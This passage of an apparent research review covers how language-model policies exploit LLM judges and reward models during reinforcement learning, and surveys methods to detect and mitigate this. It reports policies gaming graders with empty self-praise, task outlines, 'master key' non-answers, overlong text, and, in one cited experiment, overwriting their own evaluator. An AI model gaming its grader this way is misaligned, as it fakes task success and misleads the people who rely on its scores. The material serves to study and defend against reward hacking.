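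The test also depends on the rewriter, GPT-5, not changing the answers. It probably knows many of the correct answers and might fix a wrong one even when told to change only the layout. Searching the rewritten responses for the reference answers would show whether this happened, but Su reports no such search.

Layout may not be the only cause of the high scores. The suspect policy included a "Key context" section with made-up background in 55% of its HotpotQA responses, compared with at most 13% in any other run. Invented facts that support a wrong answer could persuade a judge as effectively as any header. Grading the responses with only the headers removed, and again with only the invented sections removed, would show which mattered.

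Su later replaced the judge's long prompt, which had worked examples and rules for edge cases, with a five-line prompt that has the judge check only whether the answer means the same as the reference. The judge's output, previously sampled with some randomness, is now deterministic. Su reports many further runs without another case.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for the new prompt, because only one of 16 runs went wrong under the old one. If each new run still had a 1-in-16 risk, all 16 would stay clean 36% of the time. It would take 47 runs for the chance of no failures to fall below 5%. The new judge also grades the evaluations, so a policy that fooled it would score well in both training and evaluation, as before. Grading the old exploiting responses with the new prompt would be a more direct test.

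### Regrading with stricter instructions

Essays, derivations and medical advice have no short reference answer to search for, so an alternative is to grade the responses again and tell the judge which kinds of evidence to ignore.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies trained on science questions. The judge, Qwen3-32B, scored each response against a rubric, with 1 for a perfect response. Before reinforcement learning, one policy learned to copy complete answers by a larger teacher model, which was given the rubric and told to maximize the score. The other learned by *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own responses and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the judge gave the copying policy an average score of 0.830 and the distilled policy 0.894.

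Many of the copying policy's responses consisted only of claims that they were good. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, the policy wrote that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response full marks. The distilled policy answered the same question with actual formulas and scored 0.648.

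A keyword search for such claims flagged 75.2% of the copying policy's responses and 1.7% of the distilled policy's. Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with new instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote a supporting passage for each content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. The copying policy's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the distilled policy's fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

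Nearly all of the larger drop came from the new instructions, which lowered the score to 0.422. Checking the quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. So the judge could often distinguish a claim from real content when instructed to, but the original prompt had not led it to do so.

The distilled policy's stable average is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues regraded only the flagged responses. Only 1.7% were flagged, so the average could not have fallen by more than 0.017. The result shows that this policy rarely praised its own compliance, but not how honest answers score under the strict prompt or whether the unflagged responses had other faults. A stricter prompt can also make a judge reject good answers, as happened to DeepSeek V4 Pro in the second section. Regrading a random sample of the starting policy's responses with both prompts would measure this effect.

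The choice of judge may also matter. For a table of final results, GPT-4o mini graded every response to 500 held-out questions, also with instructions to discount shortcuts. With a 7-billion-parameter student, the copying recipe scored 0.815 and the distillation recipe 0.829. With a 3-billion-parameter student, they scored 0.682 and 0.735. These gaps are far smaller than the one between 0.404 and 0.889. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the responses and the grading procedure both differ, but the GPT-4o mini scores are a reason not to treat 0.404 as an exact measure of quality.

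A keyword filter finds only the exploit it was written to detect. In a separate run, the teacher wrote complete answers without instructions to maximize the score, and the copying policy learned to write outlines instead. When asked why solid-state drives need no defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance but did neither itself, and the judge still awarded all 30 points. To catch this, Wang and colleagues needed a new filter, which flagged responses with at least five bullet points that began with instructions such as "Discuss" or "Provide". It flagged 42.6% of responses at step 896, and regrading them cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The filter can also flag valid how-to advice.

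The original scores also contained a warning sign. At step 600, all eight responses to a prompt got full marks in 41.2% of the copying policy's groups. The rubric score gives every response in such a group an advantage of zero, so it cannot steer the policy away from empty claims. These groups are also a convenient place to start reading responses.

### Reading the highest-scored responses

Someone who reads random responses will often miss a small overrated group, but sorting by score puts that group at the top. With a yes/no judge, the equivalent is to read only accepted responses. If someone had drawn three accepted responses at random from Su's SimpleQA sample, the chance that all three contained the reference answer was only 0.2%, so checking them against the references would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

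Finding no faults is less conclusive. If 30 responses checked from a high-scoring group all deserve their scores, up to about 10% of the group could still have undeserved scores at the usual 95% confidence level.

Reading the top responses can even work before training starts. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, treat the teacher in on-policy distillation as a grader. For each token $y_t$ that the student writes after the text $h_t$, the advantage is

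$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid h_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The researchers averaged this over each response from the untrained student, ranked the responses and divided them into ten bins. With one pair of models, the highest bins held mostly correct and shorter solutions to maths problems. With another pair, Qwen3-4B as the teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, they held overlong, repetitive text.

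Training made the kinds of responses in the top bins more common. With the second pair, the share of responses that ran into the length limit rose from 4.1% to 99.4%, and the share with severe repetition rose from 4.2% to 38.0%. The teacher almost never wrote such text itself, so reading its output would not have revealed that it rewarded such text. The loss curve was as smooth as in the successful run, and accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so neither revealed the problem. This check finds flaws that the starting policy already triggers, but misses those triggered too rarely to appear in the sample.

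During or after training, it is more useful to look at the responses whose scores have risen. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* compares two rates, using a stronger model as the source of gold labels:

$$\text{RHR} = P(\text{hacked}), \qquad \text{NRFR} = P(\text{hacked} \mid r_{\text{trained}} > r_{\text{start}})$$

The *reward hacking rate* (RHR) is the share of all the trained policy's responses that are hacked. The *newly rewarded failure rate* (NRFR) is the share of hacked responses among only those that scored higher than the starting policy's response to the same prompt. Suppose 300 of 1,000 responses are hacked, and 500 responses scored higher than before, including 200 of the hacked ones. RHR is then 30% and NRFR is 40%. NRFR exceeds RHR exactly when hacked responses were more likely than average to gain in score.

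In the experiments, the policy had to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward checked only the form of the response and favoured refusals. The stronger model judged 42.6% of the smallest policy's responses under that reward to be hacked. NRFR exceeded RHR for both the smallest policy (2 billion parameters) and the largest (32 billion), even under a better reward that also looked for keywords from the reference answer.

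The paper's conclusion that training creates new failures goes slightly too far, because NRFR does not account for whether the starting policy's response to the same prompt was already bad. Counting only prompts where the starting policy's response was acceptable would come closer to measuring new failures. The policies and the stronger model are also all from the Qwen3-VL family, so they may share blind spots.

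People can miss errors too. Anyone can see that a colon is not an answer, but in the grade-school maths runs described earlier, the judges accepted ordinary-looking solutions with a missing step or a wrong sum. A person skimming the top responses could easily accept them as well.

### Dating the start of an exploit

A suspicious pattern is more convincing if it was rare early in training and then spread as scores rose. To establish when this happened, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* requires two signals to cross a threshold together. The first is the average gap between the proxy score and the clean score:

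$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\left(r_{\text{proxy},i} - r_{\text{clean},i}\right)$$

where $N_t$ is the number of responses at step $t$. The second, $M(t)$, is the percentage of top-scoring responses that contain the shortcut. "Top-scoring" means a proxy score of at least 0.99, and a step needs at least 20 such responses to count. The researchers averaged both signals over five neighbouring steps. They then combined three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the shortcut (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each pair gives the first step at which both signals are high enough, and the most common of the 12 results is the official onset.

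Using two signals generally guards against two mistakes. A gap can widen because the judge starts giving higher scores for an unrelated reason, and a phrase can become common among good responses without raising their scores.

In these experiments, however, the signals overlap heavily. The proxy score was the clean score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected the shortcut, so $G$ is half the share of responses that received the bonus. A gap of 0.10 means 20% of responses received it. The onset therefore marks the spread of the shortcut and can occur without a fall in the clean score. With a real judge, computing $G$ would require gold labels, and the result would reflect all of the judge's errors combined.

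Human readers agreed well on whether a shortcut was present. Five of the researchers independently labelled 120 responses as having no shortcut, a weak one or a dominant one, without seeing the training step or the score. All five agreed on 85 responses. On 34 of the other 35, they disagreed only between neighbouring labels.

The researchers then tested whether a language model could find the onset from the training logs alone. They gave it the prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the clean scores. Their detector is an agent that chooses which steps to read, runs small analyses and keeps a record of its hypotheses. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simple monitor that read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

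| Detector | Total error over the detected runs, in steps | Runs missed out of six | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 0 | $0.46 |
| Simple monitor without scores | 217 | 3 | $0.003 |
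| Simple monitor with scores | 300 | 3 | $0.003 |

The specialized agent's total error of 120 steps understates its accuracy, because 82 of those steps come from the run with the gradual format shortcut, where its answer (step 383) was still within the range of the 12 estimates (301 to 443). Giving the simple monitor the scores did not help it, so the agent's advantage probably comes from comparing many steps and following up on suspicions. In an exploratory test with another model, the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and put the start of an exploit at step 631, though it began around step 116.

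The agent can date a problem correctly and still misidentify its cause. In one run where the policy had learned to praise its own answers, a version of the agent was only one step off in dating the problem but attributed it to a format template. Because all six runs contained a deliberately planted shortcut, the results do not show how often the detectors would wrongly flag a healthy run, or how well they would work with several natural biases at once.

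The researchers advise human auditors to pick a candidate shortcut, measure how common it is at a few widely spaced checkpoints, and then read closely around the point where it starts to rise. A good report would show that the shortcut was rare before that point, then rose sharply, and continued to earn high scores afterwards.

### Outliers in a reward model's internal states

The outlier tests for InfoRM, the reward model mentioned in the first section, do not require a list of candidate shortcuts. InfoRM compresses each response into a short vector before scoring it. Its training objective rewards vectors that predict human preferences and penalizes any other information they carry about the text. This design, called an *information bottleneck*, is meant to place responses that people would judge alike close together and exploits far from anything the starting policy wrote.

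Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, measure this with the *Cluster Separation Index*. An algorithm called DBSCAN first groups the trained policy's vectors into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_n$, without needing to know how many there are. For each cluster, $d_i$ is the distance from its centre to the nearest response by the starting policy. The index is

$$\text{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i|\, d_i$$

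where $|C_i|$ is the number of responses in the cluster. If 1,000 responses form a single cluster at a distance of 0.2, the index is 200. If 50 of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 10, it rises to 690, and those 50 contribute 500 of it. Because the index is a sum, comparing two steps requires the same number of responses from each.

In one run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, as outliers appeared, and stayed high. InfoRM only monitored that run, so a developer can use it to monitor training against a different reward model. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the method reacts with some delay and requires running the policy on a set of test prompts.

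A later version, in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tests each response separately. It uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes into account how widely the reference responses vary in each direction:

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

Here $s$ is the response's vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the starting policy's vectors. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated dimensions, with standard deviations of 5 and 0.5. A response 2 units from the mean along the first dimension has a $D^2$ of 0.16, which is ordinary, while a response 2 units away along the second has a $D^2$ of 16. The Euclidean distance is 2 for both.

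If the starting policy's vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution with $d$ dimensions, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. Each response then has a p-value, the chance that an ordinary response would lie at least as far out:

$$p = 1 - F_{\chi^2_d}(D^2)$$

In the two-dimensional example, the p-values are 0.92 and 0.0003. The test flags a response if $p$ is below 0.01. The *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability*, or MOP, is the flagged share of all responses:

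$$\text{MOP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(p_i < 0.01)$$

If the policy hasn't changed, MOP should be about 1%. MOP is always measured against the starting policy, so unlike the dip test in the previous section, it should stay high after an exploit has taken over.

The 1% baseline is only approximate. If the vectors have 100 dimensions and the mean and covariance are estimated from 1,000 reference responses, estimation error alone raises the share of ordinary new responses below the 0.01 threshold to about 8%. The researchers also discard extreme reference responses to make the rest look more normally distributed, which could raise the share further. Computing MOP on a second batch of the starting policy's responses would give a realistic baseline.

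As noted in the first section, hacked responses were far from the starting policy's responses on all 15 datasets and with all four language models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked based on excessive caution, answers that missed the point, and long or repetitive text. MOP was low early in training and rose sharply as outliers appeared. In a comparison on one dataset, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses, but Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which compares only directions, did not.

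GPT-4's labels are the main weakness of this evidence. They were based on known symptoms, so a new kind of exploit could have been labeled normal, and the researchers had no gold scores to check the labels against. The policies were also trained against reward models, so it is unclear how well the method would detect exploits of a yes/no judge.

The method does not transfer to ordinary reward models. When the researchers plotted the internal states of a standard one, the responses were more scattered, and the outliers were often not hacked. A developer therefore has to train an InfoRM just for monitoring, unless it is also the grader. (The researchers also use the distance as a penalty during training, which the next section covers.)

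### A signal inside the policy

The policy's own internal states may also give a warning. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, compare the hidden state that enters the policy's last layer with the one that leaves it:

$$\Delta E = \|h^{\text{in}}\|_1 - \|h^{\text{out}}\|_1$$

$\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $h$. If $(3, -2, 1)$ goes in and $(1, -1, 0.5)$ comes out, the sums are 6 and 2.5, so the *energy loss* is 3.5. The energy loss of a whole response is the average over all its tokens.

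Miao and colleagues found that energy loss rose gradually during reinforcement learning in four language models, on both dialogue and summarization. It rose more in responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked than in the rest. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a higher energy loss lowers the upper limit on how much information a response can carry about its prompt. This is consistent with exploits such as stock refusals, which barely depend on the question. But the upper limit can fall without making a response less relevant, and some exploits stay on topic.

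The measure requires only access to the policy's last layer, without reference answers or a special reward model. Its main drawback is that energy loss also rises in normal responses. The definition doesn't specify how large an "excessive" increase is, so each developer would have to calibrate a cutoff against responses of known quality.

### Costs and weaknesses

The checks require very different amounts of effort, and a single exploit is unlikely to get past all of them. A text search takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to run it on every response that has a short reference answer. For open-ended tasks, reading the top responses is a good way to find out what a keyword filter or a stricter prompt should look for.

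| Check | What it costs | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the reference answer | Almost nothing, if short reference answers exist | Correct paraphrases, and wrong answers that mention the right words |
| Repeating the same judge | One more verdict per response for each repetition | Any consistent bias |
| Rewriting the format | One rewrite and one new verdict per response | A rewriter that changes the answer, and exploits that rely on content |
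| Regrading with strict instructions | One longer verdict per regraded response | Exploits that the instructions or the keyword filter leave out, and invented evidence |
| Reading the top or newly raised scores | A person's time, or a stronger model | Fluent errors that the reader cannot recognize |
| Searching the logs with an agent | $0.05 to $1.56 per run in the planted tests | Natural changes in style that look like a shortcut |
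| Cluster Separation Index or MOP | Training an InfoRM, plus passing responses through it | Good responses unlike the starting policy's, and exploits that resemble them |
| Energy loss | Access to the policy's last layer, plus calibration | Normal increases during training, and exploits that stay on topic |

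## Changing the grader or the reward to remove the group

Developers can address a high-score group by changing the grader, the reward, the training objective or the text that the judge reads. Only changing the grader can remove the underlying flaw. The other changes reduce the reward for exploiting it or make it harder to reach, and one of them can also hide the group in a histogram without removing it.

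### Training a judge to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues trained their two Master-RMs on an existing set of 160,000 responses with yes/no verdicts, plus 20,000 new examples of empty answers. They made the new examples by drawing problems at random from the existing set, having GPT-4o mini solve them step by step, and keeping only the first sentence of each solution. One such sentence states that the task is to find the mode, median and average of some donations. They labelled all of these sentences "no" and made sure none overlapped with the ten master keys in their test.

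Multi-sub RM started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and was trained on the same 160,000 examples without the additions, so comparing against it shows what the additions contributed. All results are in percent. VerifyBench is a public test of judges that are given a reference answer.

| Judge | Training examples | Master keys accepted, average | Master keys accepted, worst | VerifyBench accuracy | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy |
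|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 12.6 | 31.0 | 89.05 | 80.20 |
| Multi-sub RM | 160,000 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 95.00 | 82.50 |
| Master-RM-7B | 180,000 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 94.45 | 84.40 |

Most of the improvement came from the original examples. This is a little surprising, because Qwen2.5-72B, which labelled them, accepts most master keys itself. Presumably few of the responses it labelled were empty. The added examples removed most of the remaining errors without a clear loss of accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter Master-RM did slightly worse than the small one, with an average of 0.8%.

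The additions helped much less with strings unlike the master keys. When Li and colleagues later tried a large set of other strings as complete answers, Master-RM accepted at least one of them on 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the dataset. On MATH, the figure was 9.6% for Master-RM and 10.8% for Multi-sub RM, so the 20,000 extra examples made almost no difference there. This is a harsh test, because a problem counts against the judge if it accepts even one of the many strings. Neither judge accepted any of the strings when they followed a wrong solution.

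A false positive rate of a few percent may not matter in training, because a pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other attempts. The risk is greater on problems the policy almost never solves.

Nobody has reported training a policy against a Master-RM to check this. Gupta and Joshi note that the evidence for Master-RM is entirely offline, and that only seven of the studies they reviewed tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. One of the seven tested the hardened Qwen3-30B judge, which prevented every collapse in that experiment but still had false positive rates of 8.75% to 31% on newly found strings. Retraining a judge thus removes the flaws that the new examples cover but leaves others, and whether those matter depends on what the policy tends to write.

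### Retraining a reward model

A reward model needs a different correction because its scores have no maximum. The penalty that Hong and colleagues add to the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the sum of the scores in each training batch toward zero. Suppose a batch has four pairs, each with a chosen response that scores 2 and a rejected one that scores −2. If one chosen response rises to 30, the ordinary loss falls slightly, but the sum goes from 0 to 28 and the penalty pushes the scores back down. A pair scoring 30 and −30 would sum to zero and add no penalty, so the penalty mainly discourages outliers on one side.

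With this penalty, accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, rose by more than 5%. Hong and colleagues then trained policies with RLOO, the algorithm that uses scores without rescaling them. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the responses were 40% shorter and the win rate was 7% higher, which suggests that the policy was exploiting length less. But the penalty is computed only on text from the training pairs, and it affects strange text only indirectly, by reducing the spread of hidden-state norms. These results do not show whether it would lower the score of optimized gibberish, so it is safer to claim only that it makes large errors less likely.

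Adversarial training targets specific errors in the reward model, which Bukharin and colleagues find with the two-model search described in the third section. They keep a response if the first reward model scores it above the starting policy's average and the two models' disagreement on it is at least 1.96 standard deviations above normal. Each response they keep becomes the rejected half of a new training pair, and an above-average response from the starting policy becomes the chosen half, so the method needs no human labels. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat the search on the new model.

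After two rounds, the search no longer found errors. Policies trained against the resulting reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. The best policy during training was only slightly better, so the main gain is that exploitation begins later. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

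Flaws may remain even when a search finds none, because the two reward models may share them. Adversarial training removes the errors it finds and probably makes the remaining ones harder to reach, which fits the delayed exploitation in these runs.

### Bounding the reward

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and limit how much reward an extreme score earns. The simplest way is clipping, which replaces every score outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several such methods and proposed one called Preference as Reward (PAR):

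$$r_{\text{shaped}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response by the starting policy to the same prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the shaped reward is the reward model's own estimate of the probability that the new response beats the reference. With several reference responses, PAR averages these probabilities, although a single reference worked about as well.

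Suppose the reference scores 15 and the policy writes eight responses, one of which scores 40. Its shaped reward is $\sigma(25)$, or almost exactly 1. A good ordinary response with a score of 18 gets 0.95, so a lead of 22 points shrinks to 0.05. The effect on the outlier's advantage depends on the algorithm and on how far apart the other seven scores are:

| Other seven scores | GRPO, raw scores | GRPO, shaped | RLOO, raw scores | RLOO, shaped |
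|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7 to 15.3, in steps of 0.1 | 2.47 | 2.38 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 12 to 18, in steps of 1 | 2.41 | 1.14 | 25 | 0.5 |

When the other scores are close together, shaping barely changes the outlier's GRPO advantage. All seven shaped rewards lie near 0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the remaining gap to almost its original size. When the other scores are further apart, shaping halves the outlier's advantage. It also raises the advantage of the response that scored 18 from −0.01 to 1.02, so the model can again learn from the differences between ordinary responses.

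With RLOO, the advantage falls by a factor of 50 in both cases. This matters because a training step combines many prompts, and one response with an advantage of 25 can dominate the update if advantages on other prompts are only 2 or 3 points. GRPO already prevents that by rescaling each group separately, so shaping is less useful with GRPO.

Fu and colleagues found a similar difference between algorithms. Most of their experiments used PPO, which trains a second model, the *critic*, to predict rewards and uses its predictions to compute advantages. Very large rewards make the critic hard to train. In the main comparison, they trained a 2-billion-parameter policy for one pass over the data, and DeepSeek-V3 compared its answers with the starting policy's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rates are adjusted for length, and 50% means no change.

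| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the running mean of the scores, so they rose as the policy's scores rose. In a separate test with fixed ceilings, lower ceilings did reduce reward hacking.

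PAR may succeed partly because it strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward, in addition to bounding the reward. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 0.25, so one extra point from the reward model adds at most a quarter of a point to the reward, while the KL penalty stays the same. The penalty is therefore at least four times as large relative to each point gained. Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, so a fair comparison would give the raw scores a stronger penalty too.

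PAR's benefits were smaller and less consistent with GRPO. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on raw scores, its win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the proxy score kept rising. With PAR, the win rate also fell as the proxy score rose, but it ended near 0.62. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with a win rate of 0.84 on raw scores and 0.81 with PAR.

Neither clipping nor PAR corrects the reward model. PAR keeps the scores in the same order relative to a single reference, so an overrated response remains the best in its group. PAR can also hide the high-score mode, because a histogram of shaped rewards puts the exploit at 1.00 and good ordinary responses close by at 0.95. Anyone who shapes rewards should therefore still log the raw scores and run the statistical tests on those. Bounding the reward doesn't help with a yes/no judge, because a master key already earns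 no more than a correct answer.

### Penalizing distance from the starting policy's responses

Another option is to subtract something from the reward when a response looks unlike anything the starting policy wrote. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* does this with the Mahalanobis distance $D$ in InfoRM's internal space, which the previous section described as a test for outliers. The training objective becomes

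$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y) - \gamma\, D(x,y)\,]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an exploit scores 6 points more than ordinary responses and lies at a distance of 10, while ordinary responses lie at about 2. Any $\gamma$ above 0.75 then cancels its lead.

A KL penalty subtracts little from the policy's reward while a high-score group is rare. The distance penalty depends on the response itself, so it applies in full starting with the first exploit.

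GPT-4 compared responses from policies trained in different ways. The table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses for Llama2-7B trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty.

| Compared with | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.8 / 29.3 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 27.8 / 6.4 |
| Ordinary reward model and KL penalty | 66.3 / 24.1 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 41.1 / 16.1 |
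| InfoRM without a penalty | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |
| InfoRM and KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |

On helpfulness prompts, most of the gain over the ordinary reward model came from InfoRM, and adding the distance penalty raised wins minus losses by only 4 points. The distance penalty added 23 points on harmlessness prompts, where policies trained with InfoRM alone still got worse late in training. A KL penalty worked almost as well as the distance penalty on harmlessness prompts, but it limited the policy's improvement on helpfulness prompts. Results were broadly similar for the other three language models in the study.

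The distance penalty makes the flaw harder to reach but doesn't remove it. Like the outlier tests, it needs an InfoRM and can misclassify good but unusual responses as exploits.

If developers already know what the exploit looks like, they can penalize it more directly. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which the policy could overwrite its own evaluator. The researchers found a direction in the policy's internal states that tracked this shortcut, and they reduced the advantage of responses that scored high along that direction. The share of responses that used the shortcut fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, but the policy still solved only 12.0% of the problems, up from 1.2%.

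### Changing what the judge reads

Some flaws are easier to avoid by controlling what the judge sees, as with leaving the question out of the prompt for maths. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a fix for a policy that learned to praise its own predictions. The policy simulates computer environments. Given a terminal command, for example, it reasons about what will happen and then predicts the terminal's output. A judge grades the prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the reward is the average grade multiplied by 5, for a maximum of 25. During training, the policy began adding remarks to its predictions, saying that the operation had succeeded and that all fields were correct. It also repeated key terms from the judge's prompt that tended to raise the grade.

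The developers first made sure the judge received only the text inside the tags that mark the prediction. This keeps out any self-praise in the policy's reasoning, but the remarks described above were inside the prediction, so extraction alone would not have stopped them. The developers then addressed those remarks more directly by changing the judge's prompt to separate content that has only one correct form from content that can vary. The judge grades the first kind by exact match, so adding a compliment to it earns nothing, although a compliment could still influence the grade where wording can vary.

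The third change was to add a reward that the policy cannot raise through persuasive wording. For some of the data, a program checks the prediction and gives 0 or 25, and the developers combine the judge's grade with this check at a ratio of 9 to 1. If the ratio is a weighting applied to each response, passing the check adds 2.5 points. Self-praise that raised all five grades by one would add 4.5, so a response that praised itself and failed the check could still score higher than one that passed without self-praise. The developers report that the changes worked but give no separate results for each, so it is unclear how much the check contributed.

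An experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarize suggests that using a trusted reward on a small share of training steps is often not enough. The experiment used an arithmetic checker with a deliberate flaw that rewarded the word "python", and the policy's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When a faultless checker was used on every tenth step, milder flaws only delayed learning. Preventing collapse required the faultless checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing "python".

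If a filter removes one pattern from the judge's input, the policy may switch to another, as Lyu and colleagues found when they blocked single patterns. The filter does not change the judge, so the policy can still exploit the flaw with any form of the pattern that the filter misses. Exact matching is stronger where it applies, because it replaces the judge's score with a comparison that no added phrase can pass.
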